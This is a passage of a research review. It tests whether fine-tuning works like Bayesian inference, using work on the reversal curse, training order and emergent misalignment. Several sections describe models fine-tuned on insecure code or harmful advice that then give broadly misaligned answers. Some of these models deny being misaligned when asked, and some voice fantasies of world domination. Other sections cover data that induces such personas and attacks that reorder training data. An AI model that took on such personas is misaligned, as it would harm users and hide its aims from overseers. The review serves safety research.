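Interpolation is harder to rule out. A model could estimate the distance from City 50337 to an unlisted city by copying the distance given for the listed city nearest to the unlisted one. Apart from noise in the data, the error would be at most the distance between the listed and unlisted cities. If 500 listed cities were scattered at random across the 135 million km² of land outside Antarctica, the nearest would be about 260 km away on average. Interpolation could therefore roughly match the models' accuracy without identifying the coded city.

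Cities within 2,000 km are a better test, because the training data contain no distances in that range to copy. A model that had identified Paris could estimate its distance to Brussels from what it already knew about the two cities. The fine-tuned models did worse on these cities than on more distant ones. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble producing distances unlike those in training, but a model that only interpolated between training distances would make the same errors.

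Interpolation doesn't help a model answer questions about the city's name, country or food, so those questions can distinguish interpolation from inferring the city. When the wrong options were the correct country's nearest neighbours, even a model without fine-tuning did well because it tended to pick the country in the middle, so for France the researchers used the countries around Belgium as options. Another question asked the model to choose between Paris, Marseille, Toulouse, Lyon and Nice. This test is weaker than it looks, because a model that had only worked out that the city was somewhere in France would probably choose Paris anyway.

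A single network could also interpolate distances and separately link the code name to Paris. The mixture formula doesn't allow this, because every answer that depends on the city should follow the same posterior. But before treating the near-city errors as evidence against the formula, researchers would have to check that the original GPT-3.5 can give the distance from Paris to Brussels.

### Failures the account predicts

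The mixture formula predicts failure when the correct value of z has a low prior and there is too little evidence to overcome it, or when the model can't represent that value. Xie and colleagues' small networks failed for the second reason on concepts missing from their pretraining text.

Few of the failures in large models clearly belong in this section. Ankara had a low prior probability, but hundreds of distances should have been enough evidence to overcome it. There were 42 nats of evidence for the coins with a bias of 0.7, so weak evidence can't explain the wrong answers about them.

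### Failures the account can absorb

A defender of the Bayesian account can also treat the shortcut as a hypothesis to which the model assigned a higher probability than the intended one. Examples would be the superficial grammar rules that lightly pretrained models preferred and an assistant that is malicious only about code.

The defence has limits, because a flexible hypothesis predicts each new example poorly. Suppose the rival to "City 50337 is Paris" is "City 50337 has arbitrary distances". There are about 180 possible distances between 2,000 and 20,000 km, rounded to the nearest hundred, so the rival gives each a probability of about 0.0056. The Paris hypothesis gives the observed distance a probability of about 0.25, so each new distance adds log(0.25/0.0056) = 3.8 nats in its favour. After 500 distances, the total is about 1,900 nats.

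An interpolating hypothesis does much better. If it gives the observed distance a probability of 0.15 on average (an invented figure), Paris's log-likelihood advantage is only 0.5 nats per distance, or about 255 nats in total. That is still far more than any plausible prior could offset. An exact Bayesian reasoner that could represent Paris would therefore reject both shortcuts.

Gradient descent doesn't penalise flexibility in this way. A network that has memorised the table has a very low training loss, however badly it predicted each distance the first time.

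### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues demonstrated the reversal curse, the failure to reverse a learned fact, by fine-tuning models on facts about invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". A fine-tuned model could give the description when prompted with the name, but not the reverse.

If the latent variable is who directed the film, both answers depend on it and should improve together. A defender could reply that the model has the right posterior but a poor component, because it doesn't know how to use the fact in reverse. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests this reply with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the whole training set in its prompt, the model almost always favoured the right name over three wrong ones.

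After fine-tuning on the same set, the model's accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Some celebrities had appeared in training in both orders, so the model had been trained to produce their names after a description. It now tended to produce those names whatever the description was. This shortcut is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian account, because the prompt experiment shows that the model can use a fact in reverse when the fact is in its prompt.

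*Connecting the Dots* found that models could invert functions they had been trained on in only one direction, but they could have learned to invert functions during pretraining.

The usual explanation is the training objective. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, the sentence "A is B" directly trains a model to predict B from A, and never to predict A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this by changing the objective. In masked language modelling, the network fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. For models that read only from left to right, they placed a copy of the sentence with hidden words before the full sentence and trained the model to predict the full one. Ordinary next-token training stayed near 0% on reversed questions, while both alternatives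 helped:

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked copy before the sentence | Never hiding the name to be recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, small networks trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two methods aren't directly comparable on the last two datasets, because one used BERT-Large and the other Gemma 3 4B. The last column matters more for the Bayesian account. Reversal worked only if training sometimes required the model to predict the name that the reversed question asks for.

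More evidence that the relations were reversible didn't help next-token training. The first dataset had 40,000 sequences about 1,000 entities and 20 relations, but left out the reverse of only 200 facts. An exact reasoner would have learned from the other 39,800 sequences that the relations are reversible.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single internal representation of each fact and found little sign of one. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't find a distinctive step from one to the other. The networks seem to have stored the two separately, although a nonlinear link remains possible. So even the successful methods may teach the model each direction separately, without producing a representation that both directions share.

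The reversal curse does not always hold. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names and described it in 2,200 short documents. Ordinary fine-tuning on these documents produced above-chance answers to reversed questions. They suggest that the model could use other facts to reach the answer. For instance, a model trained on "birds include eagles" could also learn that eagles have wings, and so associate eagles with birds.

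### True and false associations from one mechanism

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. The data included every person's city but only 20% of the people's languages, and the researchers then asked the models for the missing ones. In one version, the pairings matched reality, so people in Paris spoke French. Other versions paired cities with the wrong languages or linked properties that have no causal connection. The score is the correct answer's average rank among ten candidates, where 0 is best and random guessing gives 4.5.

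| Association in the training data | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Here "correct" means consistent with the invented pattern. The models learned the real association best, as a prior from pretraining would predict, but they usually learned the false ones too.

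Huang and colleagues call the false conclusions hallucinations, but a Bayesian reasoner might well draw them. Suppose there are five programming languages, and the data cover four people in each of five countries, with everyone in a country using the same language. If language had nothing to do with country, the probability of such agreement would be (1/125)⁵, or about 1 in 30 billion. That gives 24 nats of evidence for an association, enough to overcome a very sceptical prior. The experiment alone therefore doesn't contradict the Bayesian account.

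Their theory of why this happens is a bigger problem. It concerns a one-layer transformer, whose associations can be simplified to a small table of numbers:

| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Training sets three entries to 1 and leaves x free. If the network stores the table as a product of two matrices, gradient descent favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm of this table is

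√(4 + (1 − x)²)

The norm is smallest at x = 1, so the network predicts that Raul codes in Java. If gradient descent instead favoured a small sum of squares, 3 + x², x would be 0 and the network would make no prediction about Raul's language. Huang and colleagues found that a network with the two matrices merged into one failed to generalise.

The theory requires only that correct answers score higher than wrong ones by a margin. Under this theory, whether the model generalises depends on the proportion of people whose two properties both appear in training. Under Bayes' rule, the number of such people also matters, because 400 out of 2,000 is much stronger evidence than 4 out of 20.

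The same mathematics suggests a remedy for the reversal curse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training data that gave Bob as Alice's husband. In a simplified table of links between names, the marriage sets the Alice-to-Bob entry to 1. If the other entries are free, the nuclear norm is smallest when they are all 0. The identity statements also set the Alice-to-Alice and Bob-to-Bob entries to 1, and the norm is then smallest when the Bob-to-Alice entry is 1 as well.

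Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer, assuming that "wife" and "husband" have opposite representations. The added statements raised success on reversed questions from near zero to 50% in a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters.

The result contradicts the prediction that uninformative examples change nothing. "The name of Alice is Alice" is equally probable whoever her husband is, so it adds zero to the log-odds of every hypothesis about the marriage, yet it changed the model's answers.

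### Training order

The order of the examples makes no difference under Bayes' rule, but it does in the toy model of gradient descent. Suppose the model starts with two equally likely hypotheses, A and B, and a learning rate of 1. It trains on ten examples that each favour A two to one, then ten that favour B equally strongly. Exact Bayesian updating returns to 50%, but gradient descent ends up favouring B. Reversing the order makes it favour A. The later examples count for more because the first ten push the model towards one hypothesis in steadily smaller steps, while the next ten contradict the hypothesis it now favours and so produce larger steps.

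Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found that the activations of real models encode training order. They gave 16,000 famous people random aliases, divided them into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions about one group after another. They then recorded the model's activations on new questions about the aliases. The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people the probe had not been trained on.

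Training the model again on an earlier group moved that group to the recent end of the line. When the researchers instead trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six groups mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Neither the size of the activations nor the model's confidence fully explained the signal.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that, after extra fine-tuning for the task, a model could report with about 80% accuracy the training stage at which it had learned new aliases. They don't claim that models use this information in ordinary answers. The result doesn't refute the Bayesian account, since a person can also remember when they learned something without letting the date affect how strongly they believe it.

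Order effects on behaviour are more damaging to the Bayesian account. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training order determined whether a model could combine two facts in its reasoning, and in which attackers manipulated a model just by reordering its training data. The quick realignment of GPT-4o after fewer than 150 secure examples may be another case, because the most recent data outweighed thousands of earlier examples. Discounting old evidence is sensible if the world changes, but an author's character or a city's identity doesn't change between batches. A defender of the Bayesian account who appealed to discounting would therefore have to attribute it to gradient descent rather than to the evidence.

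### Prompting against fine-tuning

Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat prompting on all five of their tasks. Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting usually generalised better. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Treutlein and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Infer an unstated quantity from many small clues | Reverse or combine stated facts |
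| Existing knowledge | Real cities, familiar functions, coin biases | Invented people and mostly nonsense words |
| Examples in the prompt | Up to 200 | The whole training set, or an eighth of the largest sets |
| Main model | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

*Connecting the Dots* compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same kind of data but not the same amount. Fine-tuning used about 5,000 relevant examples for each coded city and 32,000 for Parity Learning. Treutlein and colleagues doubt that the difference in quantity explains the gap in results, because in-context performance barely changed between 10 and 200 examples, but this doesn't establish what would happen with 5,000. They also tried GPT-4o with Locations examples in its prompt, and it did better than GPT-3.5 but still worse than fine-tuning.

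Lampinen and colleagues matched the data more closely, and their results varied with the task. Prompting had a huge advantage on the celebrities and a smaller one on nonsense comparisons. In the hierarchy of categories, it helped with reversals and syllogisms but hardly at all with categories that had only one fact in the training set. They tested only Gemini, and the nonsense words may have made prompting harder.

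Perhaps fine-tuning is better at combining thousands of weak clues about a familiar concept, while prompting is better at combining a few explicit statements. The two studies fit this idea but don't establish it, because neither varied the type of task while keeping the model and the amount of data fixed. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* reports that how much transformers rely on rules, rather than on comparison with examples, depends on whether the information is stored in context or in weights.

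A gap in either direction is a problem for the idea of one shared posterior. The formula p(z | D) doesn't distinguish between evidence in the prompt and evidence in the training data, so the same evidence should produce the same belief. A defender could say that the two routes weight evidence differently, as in the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, where later examples in a prompt count for less. Prompting would then need a lower weight than fine-tuning on coded cities and a higher one on celebrities. If researchers have to choose the weight separately for each task, the shared posterior explains very little.

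The Bayesian account of fine-tuning can hold without a shared posterior, since it only requires the fine-tuned model's answers to be consistent with one another. But another result from Lampinen and colleagues is hard to reconcile even with this narrower version. They had a model write out conclusions that followed from the training data, such as reversed facts, and added them to the fine-tuning set. Performance improved and sometimes exceeded that of prompting. These additions would not help an exact Bayesian reasoner, because they already follow from the original data. The improvement therefore suggests that training makes facts available in some forms and not others.

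### Prompts that no hypothesis fits

Language models depart from Bayes' rule even when updating from prompts, where the mixture formula has a proof. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry et al., 2025) reports that small transformers tested on unfamiliar prompts are less likely than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the mixture.

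*A Research Question*, an online note on the same problem, gives an example with two tokens, A and B. In pretraining, A makes up either 2/3 or 1/3 of each sequence, but in the prompt the two tokens are equally likely. Each A doubles a Bayesian reasoner's odds for the 2/3 component and each B halves them, so the odds are 2ᵏ, where k is the number of As minus the number of Bs. After 100 random tokens, k is typically about 10 or −10, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 for one of the components. The reasoner is then nearly certain of one component, although both are wrong. An equal blend of the two would give the correct probabilities, so a transformer that keeps some weight on both does better.

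The second finding is that transformers can combine rules even when the posterior is undefined. In an invented example, one pretraining component produces even numbers in rising order and another produces odd numbers in falling order. The prompt "1, 3, 5" has zero probability under both, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. A model that has learned "odd" and "rising" as separate rules can still continue with 7. *Transcending Bayesian Inference* reports the same kind of result and suggests that transformers learn both the mixture in their training data and general algorithms.

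Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no generalised form of Bayesian inference explains such behaviour using only the training data. A defender of the Bayesian account could add an assumption beyond that data by treating "odd" and "rising" as separate latent variables, which would give the prompt a positive probability. This explanation can be tested only if researchers choose the variables beforehand.

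A different violation concerns prompts in which the order of the examples carries no information. If a Bayesian reasoner gives heads a probability of 70%, the probability-weighted average of its predictions after the next flip must also be 70%. This is called the martingale property. A reasoner that would move to 80% after heads and 60% after tails violates it, because 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) reports that transformers systematically violate the martingale property.

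These results apply only partly to fine-tuning, because they come from prompting. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Bayesian predictions from prompts don't show that gradient training is Bayesian conditioning over weights. By the same reasoning, a model that fails to infer the latent variable from prompts may still infer it through fine-tuning.

Training can also fail to settle on one component. The toy model kept equal weights on two wrong coin biases because their blend matched the data, whereas Bayes' rule would have led to just one of them. The result on combined rules applies less directly to training, but it suggests that a network could also build an answer such as x + 883 from parts it already has.

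## Experiments that test the accounts against each other

On both the Bayesian and direction accounts, the concept behind broad misalignment exists before fine-tuning, so finding it in the model at that stage can't decide between them. That finding could count against the accumulation account, on which the breadth of the misalignment is only a by-product of optimising for the narrow task. Nadaf contrasts the accumulation account with an inference account close to the Bayesian one. Like the shortcut account, the accumulation account involves no belief about an author.

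Nadaf's two accounts disagree on three questions:

| Question | Inference account | Accumulation account |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link between narrow data and broad behaviour exist before training? | Yes | No, it forms during training |
| Does blocking one subspace of the activations stop the spread? | Yes | No, because other routes remain |
| What happens if the same amount of bad data covers more domains? | The spread gets stronger | The spread gets no stronger |

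The first question is less decisive than the table suggests. If the same weights affect both financial advice and answers about politics, they already did so before training, and a supporter of the accumulation account could accept that.

### A persona subspace in the original model

Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write neutral answers to 12 questions each in medicine, finance, sports and code. He then ran each answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful. The answer was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer. For each domain, he reduced these differences to a four-dimensional subspace.

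On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces of different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average. This is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces, but random subspaces barely overlap in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Subspaces built from contrasts in writing style overlapped more, at 0.801. Nadaf therefore checked whether the persona directions were just style directions, and found that about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. So the model seems to represent a reckless writer in similar ways across domains, and mostly separately from style. He did not examine the base model, so the representation could come from pretraining or from later training as an assistant.

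Nadaf did not find the flat direction in the loss that the strongest form of the inference account predicts. Near a minimum, the loss normally rises with the square of the distance, and a flat direction would have an exponent higher than 2. Nadaf measured exponents of about 2.00 for both the persona directions and random ones. His method returned 4.00 on an artificial flat direction, so it should have detected a real one.

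### The first gradient step

Nadaf measured misalignment in two ways. First, a judge model rated sampled answers, and those scoring below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence counted as misaligned. The second measure, the margin, is the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer to each test question minus that of a fixed aligned answer, so it can detect changes too small to appear in sampled answers.

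He then calculated the first step that Adam would take on each dataset, which depends only on the sign of each weight's gradient. The table gives the cosine similarity between each direction and the one that raises the margin fastest. For comparison, it includes the total weight changes of three misaligned models published by other researchers.

| Direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code paired with the wrong requests | 0.032 |
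| First step on harmless chat | 0.024 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on insecure code with educational requests | 0.0179 |
| Total change in the published misaligned models | 0.003–0.004 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

The first step on insecure code raises the margin more than the first step on the same code with educational requests, as explaining away predicts. The difference is only about 7%, but it appeared in 69% of the 75 groups of test questions, which is very unlikely to be chance. But harmless chat scored higher than either, so a high score doesn't mean the data are bad. Only the comparison between the two versions of the same code is evidence about intent.

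In the toy model of gradient descent, the first step towards a hypothesis z is π_z × [p(d | z)/p(d) − 1]. Comparing the two versions of the code tests the bracketed term, because an educational request makes the code weaker evidence of a malicious author. The comparison doesn't test the factor π_z, because taking the sign of the gradient discards its size. To test whether training moves more slowly at first towards unlikely hypotheses, researchers would have to compare raw gradients for personas whose prior probabilities they had measured.

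Nadaf also fine-tuned models on both versions and measured the margin at six points. The first-step measurements predicted which test questions would move most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But those from one dataset predicted the results of the other nearly as well, so the measurements mostly identified questions whose answers are easy to move.

The timing of the change fits the Bayesian account poorly. Training on insecure code raised the margin by an average of 37.4 nats after 20 steps and 39.5 after 375. Training on educational code raised it by 34.5 and 35.0. The gap between the two grew only from about 3 nats to 4.5, although the first 20 steps covered about 320 of the 6,000 examples. If evidence of malice kept accumulating, the gap should have kept growing until the model was nearly certain of a malicious author.

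When sampled, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on educational code 4.5% to 8.0%. If anything, this reverses the original finding that educational requests prevent emergent misalignment. Nadaf attributes the discrepancy to misalignment being weak in models of this size. In his experiment, the effect of intent appears in the gradient but not in the answers.

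Nadaf also measured the first training step with an inoculation prompt added to the training data. The prompt turned the step away from misalignment, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. The result also held on a measure that ignores the size of the gradient, so a weaker learning signal, the mechanism Tan and colleagues favour, can't fully explain it. Nadaf did not train the inoculated models to see whether the difference lasted.

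### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf also tried two interventions on the persona subspace, setting the supposed belief by hand in the original model and holding it fixed during fine-tuning. The stronger version of the Bayesian claim requires both interventions.

For the second, he fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while subtracting the activations' component in the subspace at three layers. He stopped subtracting it before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned. Related experiments removed the subspace after training, or left the activations alone and prevented the weight updates from pointing along it.

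| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison without the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace removed during training | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace removed during training | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed only at test time | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| Weight updates along the subspace blocked | 26.6% | 26.7% |

The 0.0% comes from 2,100 answers across three training runs. A second epoch raised it only to 0.024%. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that represents the ordinary assistant, but removing only the non-overlapping part also gave 0.0%.

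Next, Nadaf added the subspace's main direction to the original model without fine-tuning. The dose is the added vector's length as a fraction of a typical activation's length.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | undefined |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | −5.8 |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | −2.8 |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | −1.4 |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | −0.2 |

A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicts that equal increases in dose add equal amounts to the log-odds. The last two increases roughly fit this, adding 1.4 and 1.2. The increase before them added 3.0, but its starting rate is based on only a few misaligned answers. At a dose of 0.50, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent.

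Together these results are the best causal evidence for a pre-existing persona, but the removal experiment has a serious problem. The model also stopped giving the bad financial advice it was trained to give. The share of such answers fell from 90% to zero, although Nadaf had set a limit of five percentage points on this drop beforehand. The bad behavior may have failed to spread to other subjects because the model learned nothing bad from its training data.

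Part of that fall comes from the measure itself, which uses the same alignment score as the main result. Still, a Bayesian reasoner that could not represent a generally reckless author should have inferred one who is reckless only about finance, since that hypothesis fits the training data just as well. Perhaps the narrow hypothesis depends on the same subspace, or perhaps removing the subspace left the model unable to learn to play any bad character. Asking the model to play such a character could distinguish these explanations, but Nadaf did not run that test.

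The random control is also weaker than it looks. It had the same number of directions as the persona subspace but probably carried much less of the model's activity. Removing another heavily used subspace might have had as large an effect as removing the persona subspace.

Blocking the weight updates had no effect. This counts against a simple version of the direction account, in which training writes the persona vector straight into a layer's output. Updates in other directions must be able to produce the same shift after later layers process them. Editing the subspace out of the weights after training also failed. The edited model became misaligned again at the same injected dose as the unedited one.

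### Spreading the data over four domains

A small example shows why an inference account would predict more misalignment from more varied data. Suppose "reckless only about finance" starts out ten times as probable as "reckless about everything". Bad financial advice fits both hypotheses equally well, so no amount of it raises the general hypothesis above its initial one chance in eleven against the narrow one. If the same amount of bad data is split evenly across finance, medicine, sports and code, three quarters of it is evidence against the narrow hypothesis. The general hypothesis then becomes much more probable than the narrow one, unless the possible hypotheses also include an author who is reckless in exactly those four domains.

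Nadaf fixed the total at about 230,000 tokens and compared a model trained on all four domains with a merged model. To make the merged model, he trained a separate model on each domain's share and added the four models' weight changes together. He also trained a model on harmless data from four domains. The table shows how much the log-probabilities of the test answers rose, in nats.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin |
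|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on four bad domains | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.3 |
| Merged from four single-domain models | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Trained on four harmless domains | 115.2 | about 77 | about 38 |

Training on all four together raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging did. But the margin of misaligned over aligned answers was 9.2 nats larger in the merged model. Nadaf had chosen the first measure as his main one in advance. The margin is arguably more relevant to the inference account, because a shift from a helpful author to a malicious one should make misaligned answers more probable relative to aligned ones. Nadaf does not know why fine-tuning also raised the log-probability of the aligned answers.

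The advantage of 12.6 nats was also well below the minimum of about 44 he had set beforehand. The model trained on bad data beat the one trained on harmless data by both measures, but that comparison doesn't test whether spreading the bad data matters. With only two domains, finance and sports together exceeded their merge by about 6 nats, while two pairs that included code showed no gain.

Sampled answers do not settle the question. The four-domain model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single-domain models, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on only code and finance gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time.

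Nadaf concludes that his results favour inference over accumulation. The removal and injection results support a persona that exists before fine-tuning, but the four-domain result depends too heavily on the measure to add much. None of the experiments distinguishes the Bayesian account from the direction account, which also predicts that one subspace controls the spread. All of them come from one researcher using LoRA on one model. Nadaf cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same kind of removal reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. He also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who report that emergent misalignment often does not appear at all in open-weights models.

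### The consistency of the misaligned persona

If a single latent variable represented a malicious assistant, a model's harmful answers and its descriptions of itself should change together. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and kept the most harmful answer to each question. They also gave each model descriptions of an aligned AI system and a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

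| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent personas and the others inverted ones. The same split appeared when a model had to pick out its own answer from a pair. The model trained on financial advice picked out 99% of its most harmful answers, while the one trained on insecure code picked out only 14%. Initial tests on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

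A defender of the single variable could reply that a malicious assistant might lie about being malicious, but would then need an independent reason why bad legal advice suggests an assistant that lies about its intentions while bad financial advice suggests one that is open about them. The difference may come from how the datasets were written. All three coherent datasets come from Turner and colleagues, and the other three come from two other groups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data's subject from the effect of its source's style.

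Other results suggest at least two variables. In a preliminary analysis, the direction that tracks harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracks self-assessment, even in the coherent models. When Weckauff and colleagues trained a model to claim consciousness before giving it the harmful data, its rate of harmful answers barely changed, but it rated itself as more misaligned. The variables may still be linked, because the inverted models also rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model did.

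### Which texts can induce the persona

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of pretraining text that such personas come from. In four open-weights models, they used sparse autoencoders to find features that become more active after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with about a fifth of the selected features made aligned models misaligned. Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated these features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and pieces written in a mocking tone. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so these web documents are only a stand-in for it.

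The researchers next fine-tuned models on documents they had selected in this way. In one version, each document became the assistant's reply to a matching question, with its content and tone left intact. In another, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. A control applied this second method to random documents. These are the results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate tested:

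| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Synthetic dialogues from the same documents | 10.4% | 6.3% |
| Synthetic dialogues from random documents | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The human-written documents also made 32% of Gemma 3's answers and 73% of Gemma 2's incoherent, so even the low misalignment rates they produced are not clear evidence of misalignment. The synthetic dialogues made far fewer answers incoherent.

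The Bayesian account can explain this difference if the latent variable has two parts, one for the character and one for who is playing it. A villain's speech on a web page is evidence about the page but only weak evidence about the assistant. A dialogue in which the assistant gives the villain's advice is much stronger evidence. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that the synthetic data attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. A more mundane explanation is that web text damages a model's ability to answer questions. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the dialogue format from that of the phrasing of text written by a language model.

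Two other results count against treating one feature's activity as the model's belief. Fine-tuning on the unedited top documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases but did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. A feature can therefore become more active without the model showing the behaviour that steering with that feature produces. The strongest features in Gemma 2 also caused different kinds of misalignment, including fantasies of world domination and strict rules about gender. The mixture formula allows z to have many such values, but these kinds of misalignment don't fit on a single scale from good to bad.

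### Predicting how far a persona spreads

The best evidence for a single underlying quantity may be the linear relationships that Mukherjee and colleagues found between a trait's rate inside the training domain and its rate outside it. Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay altered the slope for unsafe advice in Qwen2.5-14B by at most 0.13, and such choices mostly moved a model along the same line. We would expect this if training changed one quantity and both rates depended on it.

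The relationship between the rates of bad answers in different domains could also help to distinguish the accounts. If the mixture has only a helpful author and a reckless one, the rate in each domain is an average of the two authors' rates, weighted by their probabilities, so it changes linearly with the probability of the reckless author. Plotting one domain's rate against another's should then give a straight line on the percentage scale. On the direction account, a vector shifts the log-odds of a bad answer in each domain by an amount that depends on the domain's sensitivity, which gives a straight line on the log-odds scale instead.

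Mukherjee and colleagues used the probit scale, which is very similar to log-odds. The predictions differ most at high rates. The table assumes that a reckless author always gives unsafe medical advice and gives unsafe advice on home repairs 40% of the time, while a helpful author never does either. The probit line has a slope of 0.63, the value Mukherjee and colleagues found for these domains when training only the first three layers. Its starting point is invented so that the line meets the mixture at 50%.

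| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe repair advice, mixture of two authors | Unsafe repair advice, probit line |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 36% | 49% |
| 99% | 40% | 73% |

The good probit fits are therefore some evidence for the direction account, although a mixture with more than two authors could also produce a curve. A fairer test would fit both shapes to the same models.

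The results of training different layers are hard for both accounts to explain. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. If both domains depended on a single quantity in a fixed way, the choice of layers would change how far the model moved but not the slope. Steering at different depths did not reproduce this pattern, so the layers where a vector works best don't explain how training spreads. Flattery, by contrast, spread almost completely to other domains whichever layers the researchers trained.

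### A standard of proof for beliefs

Each of these studies tests part of what is needed to show that a model has a Bayesian belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, by Tsvilodub and colleagues, divides this proof into four requirements: the model should act as Bayes' rule prescribes, represent the right beliefs, use those beliefs to choose its answers, and compute the answers from them correctly.

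One experiment compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B on a flight recommendation task. One version was fine-tuned on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the user's true choices. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The latent variable is how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

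| Requirement | Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Agreement with the ideal recommendation | 84% | 69% |
| Represent | Divergence of decoded beliefs from the ideal ones (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Use | Accuracy after researchers insert a new belief | 77% | 52% |
| Compute | Gain from calculating the answer exactly from the decoded beliefs | 2 points | 9 points |

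Both models met the first two requirements to some degree. Only the model trained on the Bayesian assistant met the last two, and only in part. The model trained on true choices encoded beliefs that it did not fully use, and testing only its answers could not have revealed this. Even in the better model, a probe could read the belief in the upper layers, where changing it no longer affected the recommendation.

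Tsvilodub and colleagues used fine-tuning only to teach models how to form beliefs, and tested the beliefs each model formed from the five rounds in its prompt. To apply the same standard to beliefs that come from fine-tuning itself, researchers would need many such beliefs, and training a separate model for each would be expensive. They could avoid this with a larger version of the Coins experiment, training one model on hundreds of named coins with a different number of flips for each. For coins with a true bias of 0.7, the exact log-odds favoring 0.7 over 0.8 would average about 0.6 nats after 20 flips, 2.3 after 80 and 9 after 320.

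Researchers would test whether the model's answers about each coin reflect the right beliefs by comparing them with the exact posterior for that coin's flips. They would also repeat the training with the flips in a different order and with more epochs, neither of which should change the answers.

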